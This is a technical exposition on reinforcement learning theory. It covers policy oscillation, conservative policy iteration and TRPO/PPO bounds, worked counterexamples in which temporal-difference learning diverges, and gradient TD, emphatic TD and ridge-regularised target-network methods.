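Bertsekas's example has two states. Under the policy *stay*, the system remains in state 1 with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 1; otherwise, it moves to state 2 and earns nothing. Under the policy *leave*, it always moves from state 1 to state 2 and earns nothing. From state 2, it returns to state 1 without reward. The critic estimates the values of states 1 and 2 as $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is its only weight. The discount factor is 0.99.

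Under *leave* all rewards are zero, so evaluation gives $w=0$. Both states then look equally good, and the immediate reward makes *stay* the better choice. Evaluating *stay* by temporal differences gives $w\approx7.96$. With only one feature, the critic must value state 2 at twice state 1, so it now values state 2 at 15.9. Leaving appears to be worth 15.8 and staying 9.6, so the next policy is *leave* again. Policy iteration therefore alternates forever between *stay*, the best policy, under which the true value of state 1 is about 82, and *leave*, under which it is 0.

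Results from Tetris suggest that this matters beyond toy problems. Bertsekas reports that temporal-difference methods with a standard set of 22 features reached average scores of a few thousand, while random search over the weights of the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000. The features could therefore support a far better policy than policy iteration found. Bertsekas attributes the low scores to oscillation between poor policies, but the scores alone don't prove that explanation. Approximate linear programming and a policy gradient method also scored only a few thousand, although neither alternates between policy evaluation and improvement in this way.

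Aggregation prevents oscillation by restricting the critic. Its simplest form groups states and gives each group a single value. Bertsekas (2010) explains in *Approximate Policy Iteration* that policy iteration then converges to one policy and the better bound applies. In the two-state example, putting both states in one group makes *stay* the better choice under any weight. However, aggregation makes the critic less flexible, and a deep network does not have this structure.

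Geoffrey Gordon proved in 2000 that a version of SARSA, an on-policy method that learns a Q-function from data generated by its current policy, keeps its weights in a bounded region when the Q-function is linear in its features. The weights may oscillate within that region forever, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

### Recovering improvement with small steps

In the two-state example, each round replaces the whole policy. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which changes only a little of it. If $\pi'$ is the policy that looks best under the critic, the new policy follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy $\pi$ otherwise:

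$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi'.$$

The analysis uses the advantage of an action, which is the extra reward from taking that action once and then returning to $\pi$. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the states that $\pi$ visits, and let $M$ be its largest absolute value in any state. If $J$ is the expected discounted return, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha\bar A}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma M\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

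The first term is the gain if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The second bounds the loss from visiting different states. It is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the return if $\bar A$ is positive. The guarantee covers only the return averaged over starting states.

The guaranteed gain is largest at a step of $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\bar A/(4\gamma M)$, where $\bar A$ is the average advantage and $M$ is the largest. At $\gamma=0.99$ this step is at most about 0.0025, so the new policy can follow $\pi'$ in only about one of every 400 decisions. If $\bar A=0.1$ and $M=1$, the step is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0013, although the return can be as high as 100.

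In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues extended this result from mixtures to arbitrary stochastic policies, as the basis for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Let $L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}})$ be the return predicted from the advantages in the states that $\pi$ visits. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max},$$

where $M$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. $D_{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. An algorithm that maximised the right side exactly in each round would never lower the return.

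At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is $39{,}600\,M D_{\max}$. The predicted gain can be at most $M\sqrt{2D_{\max}}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if

$$D_{\max} < \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{8\gamma^2} \approx 0.000013.$$

Such steps are too small for practical training. The implemented version of TRPO drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence over the sampled states to a fixed value. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 in their experiments, nearly 800 times the largest divergence for which the bound could guarantee anything. Limiting only the average also allows a large change in rarely visited states. The implementation estimates advantages from samples, solves the constrained problem approximately, and checks a step against the predicted return, not the true one.

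Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor used in many large training runs, departs further from the theorem. Its objective clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave that range, because a gradient step for one state also changes the network's output for others. Most TRPO and PPO updates may still improve the policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

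Even the exact algorithm guarantees improvement only in the discounted return. On the one-state plant with $a=1.2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a method could start from the stabilising gain 0.5, improve steadily until it reached the optimum, and end with an unstable policy.

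## Examples in which value learning diverges

The error bounds for approximate policy iteration assume that the critic gets within some distance $\delta$ of the true value function. Temporal-difference (TD) learning may never get that close, and its weights can grow without limit even on a problem with two states and no rewards. The usual explanation is the deadly triad, the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule of thumb that any two of the three are safe together. This rule is correct for linear features and a fixed policy, for reasons that can be explained with a single matrix.

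### The matrix that decides stability

Suppose the critic is linear, $\hat V_w(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the feature values of state $x$. The TD rule then becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\phi(x')^\top w - \phi(x)^\top w\big]\phi(x).$$

This is a semi-gradient rule. It treats the target $r+\gamma\phi(x')^\top w$ as a constant when differentiating the squared error, even though the target also depends on $w$. The usual gradient descent guarantee that a small enough step reduces the error therefore does not apply.

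To see what the rule does on average, let $x$ come from some sampling distribution and let $x'$ be the state that follows it under the policy being evaluated. The expected update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(b - Aw), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\big(\phi(x)-\gamma\phi(x')\big)^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[r\,\phi(x)].$$

The update has a fixed point $\bar w$ that satisfies $A\bar w = b$. Each step multiplies the error $w-\bar w$ by $I-\alpha A$. For small $\alpha$, the error shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, the weights diverge from almost every starting point. With a single weight, $A$ is a number and only its sign matters. $A$ does not depend on the rewards, so most counterexamples set them to zero.

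### Sampling from the policy's own distribution

A policy's stationary distribution is the one that a step of the policy leaves unchanged. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning converges when the samples come from this distribution. The heart of the argument is short. Take any weights $w$ and write $v(x)=\phi(x)^\top w$. Then

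$$w^\top A w = \mathbb{E}[v(x)^2] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x)v(x')] \;\ge\; \big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big)\mathbb{E}[v(x)^2] - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')^2],$$

because a product is at most half the sum of the squares. If $x$ has the stationary distribution, so does $x'$, and the two averages on the right are equal. The right side becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(x)^2]$, which is positive unless $v$ is zero everywhere. So $A$ is positive definite, and its eigenvalues all have positive real parts.

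The theorem requires a fixed policy, linearly independent features, and step sizes that shrink slowly enough for learning to continue but fast enough for the sampling noise to average out. It also covers TD($\lambda$), a family of methods that mix bootstrapped targets with longer stretches of observed rewards. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the rule above, and setting $\lambda=1$ removes bootstrapping.

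Under any other sampling distribution, $x'$ may fall more often than $x$ in states where $v$ is large, and the subtracted term can then outweigh the first. Learning still tolerates a small mismatch. If no state is more than $\rho$ times as likely to be the next state as to be the sampled one, the same argument with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that learning is stable whenever $\gamma^2\rho<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this allows a mismatch of only about 2%. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state a converse in a shorter account of their work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*: for every sampling distribution that differs from a given stationary distribution, there is a system with that stationary distribution, and a linear critic, for which TD(0) diverges.

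The stationary distribution is of little use in regulation problems. A noise-free plant under a stabilising policy converges to the target, so its stationary distribution puts all its probability on that one point, where there is nothing to learn. Engineers therefore use data from the approach to the target, from exploration noise and from restarts, which the theorem does not cover.

### A two-state example

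The smallest counterexample has one weight. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses a version in which state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and every reward is zero. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the critic estimates the values as $w$ and $2w$. Both true values are zero, which $w=0$ represents exactly.

Start at $w=1$ with $\gamma=0.99$. The critic values the states at 1 and 2, and the target in both is $0.99\times2=1.98$. An update in state 1 sees an estimate that is 0.98 too low and raises $w$ by $0.98\alpha$. An update in state 2 sees an estimate that is 0.02 too high and lowers $w$ by $0.04\alpha$. If the learner samples both states equally often, the increases win. In general,

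$$A = \tfrac12\cdot1\cdot(1-2\gamma) + \tfrac12\cdot2\cdot(2-2\gamma) = \frac{5-6\gamma}{2},$$

which is negative whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is $-0.47$. With a step size of 0.1 the weight grows by 4.7% per step, or about 99-fold in 100 steps. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and more data of the same kind doesn't stop it.

If a fraction $p$ of the samples comes from state 1, then

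$$A = 4(1-\gamma) - p\,(3-2\gamma).$$

Under the stationary distribution, $p=0$ and $A=0.04$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so learning is stable. Divergence begins once $p$ passes 3.9%, and Kang's version has $p=0.99$. The problem has only one policy, so "off-policy" here refers to how often the learner samples each state. The weight can diverge even when the samples come from the policy's own trajectories. For example, if every trajectory starts in state 1 and is cut off after 20 steps, 5% of the samples come from state 1, which is enough to cause divergence.

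Solving $Aw=b$ directly, instead of taking small steps, avoids the problem. Here the equation is $-0.47w=0$, which gives the correct value, zero. The sign of $A$ determines whether small steps lead towards the solution, but doesn't change the solution itself. Least-squares temporal difference learning, the method that Krauth and colleagues analysed for LQR, is based on this idea. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) describes the method as relatively robust to off-policy data, but its computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights. $A$ has 225 entries for the 15 weights of the cart and pole's Q-function, and would have a trillion for a million weights. In a deep network, the features also change during training.

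A third method is repeated regression, also called fitted value iteration. It freezes the current weight inside the targets, fits a new weight to them by least squares, and repeats. Each fit is an ordinary regression with fixed targets, and target networks approximate this procedure. In the two-state example, the target in both states is $2\gamma w$, so the new weight $u$ minimises

$$(u-2\gamma w)^2 + (2u-2\gamma w)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u = \tfrac{6\gamma}{5}\,w.$$

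This also diverges when $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the weight grows by 18.8% per round, or about 30-million-fold in 100 rounds. At $w=1$ the two states have values 1 and 2, and the Bellman update gives both a target of 1.98. Because the critic must value state 2 at twice state 1, its best fit to these targets is 1.188 and 2.376, which raises the larger value above its original 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains geometrically why the sampling distribution matters. Under the stationary distribution, the Bellman update shrinks differences in the same weighted norm that the regression minimises, and a least-squares fit never lengthens a vector in that norm. Under other sampling the two norms differ, and the fit can lengthen differences that the update has shrunk.

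### Baird's counterexample

The two-state critic is very restricted, which might suggest that richer features would cure the problem. Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that they need not. It has six states. States 1 to 5 each lead to state 6, state 6 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The critic has seven weights, one shared by all the states and one for each state:

$$\hat V(i) = w_0 + 2w_i \quad (i=1,\dots,5), \qquad \hat V(6) = 2w_0 + w_6.$$

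Baird's critic has a separate weight for every state, so it can represent any value function on the six states, as a table could. If the learner samples all six transitions equally often, a table would still learn the true value, zero, but Baird's critic diverges.

The estimates diverge because the states share the weight $w_0$. Suppose the estimate for state 6 is much higher than the others. The targets for states 1 to 5 are then above their estimates, so updating any of these states raises $w_0$. This also raises the estimate for state 6, which determines the targets. Only the update in state 6 lowers $w_0$, and its error is only $(1-\gamma)\hat V(6)$. The learner makes five upward updates for each downward one. If it sampled from the policy's own stationary distribution, it would update only state 6, and the estimate there would fall.

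States 1 to 5 play identical roles, so the average dynamics reduce to a system of two variables, the common estimate for those five states and the estimate for state 6. The eigenvalues of this system show that learning diverges when $\gamma$ exceeds $14/15$, or about 0.933. At $\gamma=0.99$ with a step size of 0.1, the estimates grow by about 0.7% per step.

### Divergence without all three ingredients

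The rule that any two ingredients are safe together fails once the policy changes during learning or the critic is nonlinear.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem covers only a fixed policy. Many ADP methods use a greedy policy, which picks the best action under the current critic and so changes at every update. Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2012) shows several of these methods diverging on a control problem with three time steps. The state is a single number that starts at zero. Each of two actions adds a number $a$ to the state and incurs a penalty of $0.01a^2$. The final penalty is the square of the state, so the best policy is to do nothing. The critic at each time step is a quadratic in the state with a fixed curvature and an adjustable slope.

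Dual heuristic programming is an ADP method that trains the critic's gradient with respect to the state. Fairbank and Alonso studied a problem in which the critic's slopes follow a linear recursion under this method, and they found settings that make the recursion unstable for every small step size. On the same problem, they also observed divergence in heuristic dynamic programming and even in TD(1), which does not bootstrap. The greedy policy chose every action, so the data were on-policy. However, the critic cannot represent the true value function, because its curvature at the last step is fixed at 0.01 and the true curvature is 1.

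Nonlinearity can cause divergence even with a fixed policy and stationary sampling. In an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, three states form a ring, and at each step the system either stays put or moves to the next state, with equal probability. In the long run all three states are equally likely. Rewards are zero, and the critic has a single weight $w$. As $w$ increases, the vector of three estimated values rotates in a plane and slowly lengthens by a factor $e^{\varepsilon w}$, tracing a spiral.

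The Bellman update turns this vector by 60 degrees in the same direction and shortens it to $\gamma/2$ of its length. The target is therefore closer to the true value, zero, but the critic cannot move straight towards it. It can only move along the spiral, and the direction that reduces the distance to the target is forwards, which also means outwards. The target then turns ahead by another 60 degrees, and the chase never ends. In the limit of small steps, the weight changes at a rate proportional to

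$$\Big[\tfrac{3}{8}\gamma - \varepsilon\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\big)\Big]\,\|\hat V_w\|^2,$$

where $\hat V_w$ is the vector of estimates. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is positive for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.49. The spiral approaches zero only as $w$ tends to minus infinity, and learning moves $w$ the other way.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their critic "somewhat contrived" and present it as a warning against assuming convergence, but they don't reject nonlinear critics altogether. They leave open whether neural networks can diverge in the same way. Each of these examples is enough to disprove the claim that semi-gradient TD keeps its weights bounded for every critic and every data distribution. Their inventors chose the features and sampling to produce divergence, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it happens in practice.

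### Why data-driven LQR is safe

Learning a Q-function for LQR from recorded transitions involves all three elements of the deadly triad. The critic is a quadratic with a limited number of weights, its targets contain its own estimates, and the data come from an exploratory input while the learner evaluates a different, noise-free gain. Yet the method finds the exact answer when the data contain no noise.

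One is Bellman completeness, the property that the Bellman update of any function in the chosen class stays in the class. Quadratics have this property in LQR because the next state is linear in the current state and input. For a fixed gain $K$ there is a matrix $M$ such that, for all weights $w$,

$$\phi(x',-Kx')^\top w = \phi(x,u)^\top M w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \Sigma\,(I-M), \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,u)\phi(x,u)^\top\big].$$

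This problem has no discount factor. Persistence of excitation makes $\Sigma$ invertible. The eigenvalues of $M$ are zeros and products of pairs of eigenvalues of the controlled system. If $K$ is stabilising, they all have magnitude below 1, so $I-M$ is also invertible. The equation $Aw=b$ therefore has exactly one solution. That solution is the true Q-function, whatever distribution the data came from, because the true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation at every transition.

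The other reason, which matters as much as completeness, is that these methods solve for the weights directly. The earlier evaluation of the gain 1.5 on the one-number pole used three transitions, with pushes of 0, $-1$ and $-2$ from tilt 1. Solving the three equations gives the exact Q-function. If a learner instead applies semi-gradient TD to the same transitions, sampled equally often, with features $x^2$, $xu$ and $u^2$, the weights diverge. The matrix $A$ has one eigenvalue of about 5.45 and a pair at about $-0.017\pm0.142i$, and the pair's negative real part causes the divergence. At a step size of 0.1, the error grows by 0.18% per step, or about sixfold every 1,000 steps.

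Repeated regression does converge on these data. In a complete class, the regression reproduces the Bellman update exactly if the data are noiseless and identify all the weights. The learner then runs the exact recursion, which converges for a stabilising policy. On the one-number pole, the error falls to a quarter of its previous value in each round after the first, because the policy halves the tilt and the cost depends on its square. Baird's critic is also complete, since it can represent every function on its six states. Repeated regression there multiplies the estimates by $\gamma$ each round, shrinking them, while semi-gradient TD diverges. Completeness alone therefore does not guarantee that semi-gradient TD converges.

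The critic in the two-state example is not complete, because the Bellman update turns the estimates $(w,2w)$ into $(2\gamma w,2\gamma w)$, which the critic cannot represent. Both methods diverge in this example once $\gamma$ exceeds $5/6$. The critic can represent the true value function, but that isn't enough, because it must also be able to represent the targets computed along the way.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports simulations of repeated regression on two problems. On a one-state LQR problem with $\gamma=0.95$, regression with quadratic features came within 0.001 of the optimal value function everywhere on the grid in about ten rounds. This was an easy test because the method had the true model and a full grid of states and actions. On a model of economic growth, the features could represent the optimal value function to within 0.0002 but not the Q-function,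 and repeated regression on the Q-function stalled with an error of 1.65. With a feature that matched the Q-function's true form, the error fell below 0.0001.

Completeness is also harder to achieve than accurate representation, because adding features can destroy it. In the two-state example, a critic with no features, which always outputs zero, is complete. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 makes it incomplete, and adding a second feature that separates the two states restores completeness. A larger network can represent the value function at least as well as a smaller one it contains, but its Bellman updates may fall further outside the class of functions it can represent. Small changes to the plant can also destroy completeness. For example, if the cart's motor has a maximum force, the best policy is no longer linear and its value function is no longer quadratic.

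### Accuracy of the solution

Even when the weights converge, the values they give may be poor. Under stationary sampling, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the error of the TD($\lambda$) solution $\bar w$ by a multiple of the smallest error that any weights could achieve:

$$\|\hat V_{\bar w}-V^\pi\| \le \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\min_w\|\hat V_w - V^\pi\|.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square size over the stationary distribution. At $\lambda=1$ the factor is 1, so the solution is the best fit. At $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 100, although the Pythagorean theorem gives a sharper factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7.

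The policy *stay* from the earlier example of policy oscillation shows this loss. The best fit to its true values is a weight of about 70, with a root-mean-square error of 21, but TD(0) settles at a weight of 7.96, with an error of 73. *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) gives an example in which the approximation gets progressively worse as $\lambda$ falls from 1 towards 0 and can become very poor.

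No such bound holds off-policy. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) showed that the error of the solution can be arbitrarily large even when the critic can represent the true value function well. If the rewards in the two-state example are changed so that the true values are 1 and 2.01, a weight of 1 gives values within 0.01 of both. But if 3.92% of the samples come from state 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, then $A$ is 0.000016 and the solution is $w\approx-11.2$, so the critic values the states at about $-11$ and $-22$. Solving directly gives this answer at once. Semi-gradient TD also converges to it, because $A$ is still positive, but very slowly, because $A$ is so small. If all the samples came from state 2, the solution would be $w=1.005$.

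The error becomes large because $A$ is nearly singular, so a small mismatch between the features and the true values changes the weights greatly. If the features represent the value function exactly, the solution is correct whenever $A$ is invertible. In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter build a three-state example with two features that can fit the true values to within 0.0001. They find two sampling distributions at which $A$ is singular, and the error grows without limit as the sampling distribution approaches either one. Penalising large weights, a common precaution, does not reliably prevent large errors.

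An engineer using a few fixed features can compute $A$ from the data and check how close it is to singular, but there is no equally simple check for a deep network. With off-policy data, a network that could represent the value function almost perfectly may still learn it with a large error, so the network's capacity alone does not limit the $\delta$ in the bounds for policy iteration.

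## Learning rules changed so that they converge

Semi-gradient TD does not follow the gradient of any known objective, so even a very small step may make no progress. Gradient TD methods choose an objective and descend it. Other methods keep the semi-gradient step but reweight the samples or change the targets. Most of the theorems are about evaluating one fixed policy. A rule that converges can still converge to poor values.

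### Which error to minimise

Minimising the average squared TD error, an obvious objective, gives wrong values. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) shows why with a small example. A start state leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The episode then ends with reward 1 from the good state or 0 from the bad state. Without discounting, the true values of the start, good and bad states are 1/2, 1 and 0. At these values the first step has a TD error of plus or minus 1/2 and the second has none, so the squared errors add up to 1/4 per episode. Valuing the good state at 3/4 and the bad state at 1/4 spreads the error over both steps and lowers the total to 1/8.

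The Bellman error averages the TD error in each state before squaring it. In the example, the two errors from the start state then cancel, and the true values give the minimum. But an unbiased estimate of the gradient needs two independent next states from the same state, which usually requires a simulator. In a noise-free plant, one next state is enough, because each state and action always lead to the same next state.

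The problem returns even there when states share features. Suppose the start state is split into two states, one leading to the good state and one to the bad, and the critic's features are the same for both. The Bellman error is again smallest at 3/4 and 1/4. A critic that receives only the pole's angle has a similar problem.

Sutton and colleagues therefore count only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. With $A$ and $b$ from the expected TD update and $C=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$, the projected Bellman error is

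$$J(w) = (b-Aw)^\top C^{-1}(b-Aw).$$

It is zero exactly where $Aw=b$, the fixed point of semi-gradient TD. In the example, that fixed point gives the good and bad states their correct values.

### GTD2 and TDC

The direction of steepest descent is $A^\top C^{-1}(b-Aw)$. This is a product of averages, which a single transition cannot estimate without bias. Sutton and colleagues add a second set of weights $h$ that learns $C^{-1}(b-Aw)$ as the main weights change. The product $\phi(x)^\top h$ is then a least-squares prediction of the TD error $\delta$ from the features:

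$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,[\delta - \phi(x)^\top h]\,\phi(x).$$

Two rules for the main weights follow from two ways of writing the gradient. They are GTD2 and TD with gradient correction (TDC):

$$\text{GTD2:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\phi(x)-\gamma\phi(x')]\,\phi(x)^\top h,$$

$$\text{TDC:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(x) - \alpha\gamma\,\phi(x')\,\phi(x)^\top h.$$

The first term of TDC is the ordinary TD update, and the second corrects it. Either rule takes about twice as much computation as TD.

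Sutton and colleagues prove that both rules converge to the TD fixed point with probability one. The proof requires linear function approximation, invertible $A$ and $C$, transitions drawn independently from one distribution with bounded second moments, and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. The sign of $A$ doesn't affect convergence, because $A^\top C^{-1}A$ is positive definite whenever $A$ is invertible. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.99$, $A$ is $-0.47$ and semi-gradient TD diverges, but GTD2 with both step sizes at 0.1 eventually shrinks the weight by 0.9% per step.

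TDC also needs the auxiliary weights $h$ to learn fast enough. The theorem assumes that $\alpha/\beta$ tends to zero, so that $h$ tracks its target while $w$ barely changes. In the two-state example with small steps, TDC converges only if $\beta$ exceeds $0.188\alpha$. Below that, the correction lags and the weight still diverges.

Gradient TD also converges on the one-number pole, where semi-gradient TD diverged on three recorded transitions. The convergence argument requires only that $A$ and $C$ be invertible, even without discounting. Both are invertible here, so GTD2 finds the exact Q-function, but it takes far longer than solving the three equations directly. Even with perfect auxiliary weights and a step size of 0.02, the slowest-shrinking part of the error takes about 3,100 steps to halve.

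The slowness comes from $A$ appearing twice in the gradient. When all the samples in the two-state example come from state 2, $A=0.04$ and $C=4$. Semi-gradient TD then shrinks the error at a rate of $0.04\alpha$, while exact gradient descent shrinks it at only $0.0004\alpha$. TDC can avoid much of this delay in practice because its auxiliary weights start at zero, which makes its first updates nearly the same as TD's.

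In four small on-policy tests by Sutton and colleagues, TDC learned about as fast as TD, and GTD2 was slower. In a larger test on $9\times9$ Go, with 63,303 weights, the differences between TD, TDC and GTD2 were probably not significant. But TD is already guaranteed to converge on-policy, and the tests used fixed step-size ratios, which the TDC theorem does not cover. In the only off-policy test, Baird's counterexample, TD diverged and the gradient methods converged.

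These rules are only as accurate as the TD fixed point. In the version of the two-state example with true values of 1 and 2.01, gradient TD converges to the same poor weight as semi-gradient TD, about $-11.2$, but more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, semi-gradient TD halves its distance to that solution in about 430,000 steps, while exact descent on the projected Bellman error takes about 100 billion.

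### Trajectories and sample weights

Each state in a plant's trajectory depends on the one before, which violates the 2009 proofs' assumption that transitions are drawn independently. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this assumption for methods in which one set of weights learns much faster than another. Their main step is to show that the fast weights never grow beyond a multiple of the largest slow weights so far. From this they prove that all the weights stay bounded and converge, without forcing them into a preset region. The result gives the first proof that TDC($\lambda$), the version of TDC with longer returns, converges with probability one for linear critics and off-policy data.

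The theorem still requires that the data have a unique stationary distribution and that the averaged update have a single equilibrium, to which it converges from every starting point. Linear TDC meets the second condition when $A$ and $C$ are invertible, but a network with several local solutions does not. The first condition causes the same difficulty in regulation as it does in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem.

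Emphatic TD keeps the semi-gradient step and a single set of weights but changes how much each sample counts. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe its weighting as the discounted number of visits the evaluated policy would make to each state, starting from the sampled states. In the two-state example with equal sampling, state 1 gets a weight of 0.5 and state 2 a weight of 99.5, so state 1's share falls to 0.5%, well below the 3.9% at which divergence begins.

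With linear critics, this weighting guarantees convergence. Unlike gradient TD with the original weighting, it also bounds the error of the solution. The drawback is variance, because a learner must estimate the weights from products of action-probability ratios along the trajectory. Learning the weights with a second TD model avoids the products but adds another source of error. Manek and Kolter give an example in which a penalty on the second model makes the value error arbitrarily large.

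### Gradient TD with neural networks

The value functions a network can represent form a curved set, and projecting onto a curved set takes too much computation. *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation* (Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2009) instead projects onto the tangent plane at the current weights. The gradient $\nabla_w\hat V_w(x)$ replaces the features. The tangent plane turns as the weights change, which adds a term with second derivatives of the critic to both update rules. This term takes one more gradient calculation, so the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

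Maei and colleagues state that both rules converge with probability one to a set of locally optimal solutions, but they write out the proof only for GTD2. They assume a finite number of states and a critic with three continuous derivatives, and they use projection to keep the weights in a bounded region. They also assume that $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_w\hat V_w\nabla_w\hat V_w^\top]$ is invertible, which cannot hold if the network has more weights than there are states. A local minimum may have a projected error above zero, and then it is not a TD fixed point.

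In tests on the spiral critic of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, TD diverged, while GTD2 and TDC approached the correct values. The theorem does not cover this example because the best weight is minus infinity. On $9\times9$ Go with a logistic critic, TDC predicted about as well as TD, and GTD2 did slightly worse.

Few researchers adopted the second-derivative term. Patterson and colleagues avoid it by rewriting the Bellman error. Let $\bar\delta(x)$ be the average TD error in state $x$. For any number $y$, the largest value of $2yh-h^2$ over all $h$ is $y^2$, so

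$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\delta(x)^2] = \max_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[2\bar\delta(x)h(x)-h(x)^2\big].$$

The best $h$ predicts the average TD error in each state. Learning becomes a saddle-point problem in which a second network maximizes the right side while the critic minimizes it. Each sample needs only one next state because $\bar\delta$ is no longer squared.

Restricting $h$ to a smaller class of functions gives a projected error. This error is the objective of Sutton and colleagues when $h$ uses the critic's own linear features, and that of Maei and colleagues when $h$ uses the critic's gradient as features. Patterson and colleagues require the class to be convex, which they consider a mild condition because kernel spaces can describe many networks. However, the functions that a network with a fixed number of units can represent generally do not form a convex set.

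Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, extend this approach to longer returns. They expect the GTD2 version to reach a local optimum. Their TDC version omits Maei and colleagues' second-derivative term, and its update is biased until $h$ is accurate. They report that nobody has proved it converges with networks.

A third version, TDRC, did best in their experiments. It adds a penalty that pulls the auxiliary weights towards zero, but this also makes the rule more like semi-gradient TD, so it can diverge again. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.99$, TDRC converges only if the penalty coefficient is below 0.47. With the commonly used coefficient of 1 and both step sizes at 0.1, the main weight grows by about 0.8% per step.

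Elelimy and colleagues put the TDRC critic into PPO and compared the result, Gradient PPO, with ordinary PPO on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 30 runs each. Gradient PPO earned clearly more reward on Ant and HalfCheetah and about the same on Walker and Hopper. They also tested QRC($\lambda$), a Q-learning version that learns from each transition as it arrives and stores none. It beat StreamQ, an earlier method of this kind, in all five games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. However, they tuned their own methods on these tasks and ran PPO and StreamQ with standard or published settings, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

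### Frozen targets and ridge penalties

Target networks alter the target instead of the objective. In their simplest form they amount to repeated regression, which on its own still diverges in the two-state example. A ridge penalty adds $\eta\|u\|^2$ to the mean squared error of the new weights $u$. The new weight in the example is then

$$u = \frac{3\gamma}{2.5+\eta}\,w.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the numerator is $2.97w$, so the iteration converges if $\eta$ is above 0.47.

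*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves convergence for several linear methods that combine a ridge penalty with a slowly moving target network. The target update includes two projections. The results cover policy evaluation and Q-learning, including Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy. The methods converge to a regularised fixed point rather than the original TD solution. For policy evaluation, this fixed point satisfies $(A+\eta I)w=b$.

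That limit can be bad. If the rewards in the two-state example are $-0.98$ and $0.02$ instead, the true values are 1 and 2, which a weight of 1 represents exactly. Then $b=-0.47$, and the regularised solution is $-0.47/(\eta-0.47)$.

| Ridge weight $\eta$ | Error multiplied per round by | Regularised solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.188 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.142 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | −15.7 |
| 1 | 0.849 | −0.89 |
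| 10 | 0.238 | −0.05 |

Every penalty large enough to make the iteration converge makes it converge to a weight with the wrong sign. Estimating zero for both states would be more accurate than any of these limits.

Manek and Kolter make the same objection with a three-state example whose true values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05. For one sampling distribution, no ridge weight gives a smaller error than estimating every value as zero. For another, which draws 90% of the samples from the third state, the unregularised solution is reasonable, but the error grows without limit as the ridge weight approaches 0.063. The best ridge weight also depends on the sampling distribution, so a fixed weight can become a poor choice as the policy changes. They report similar failures in a nine-state example with a neural network.

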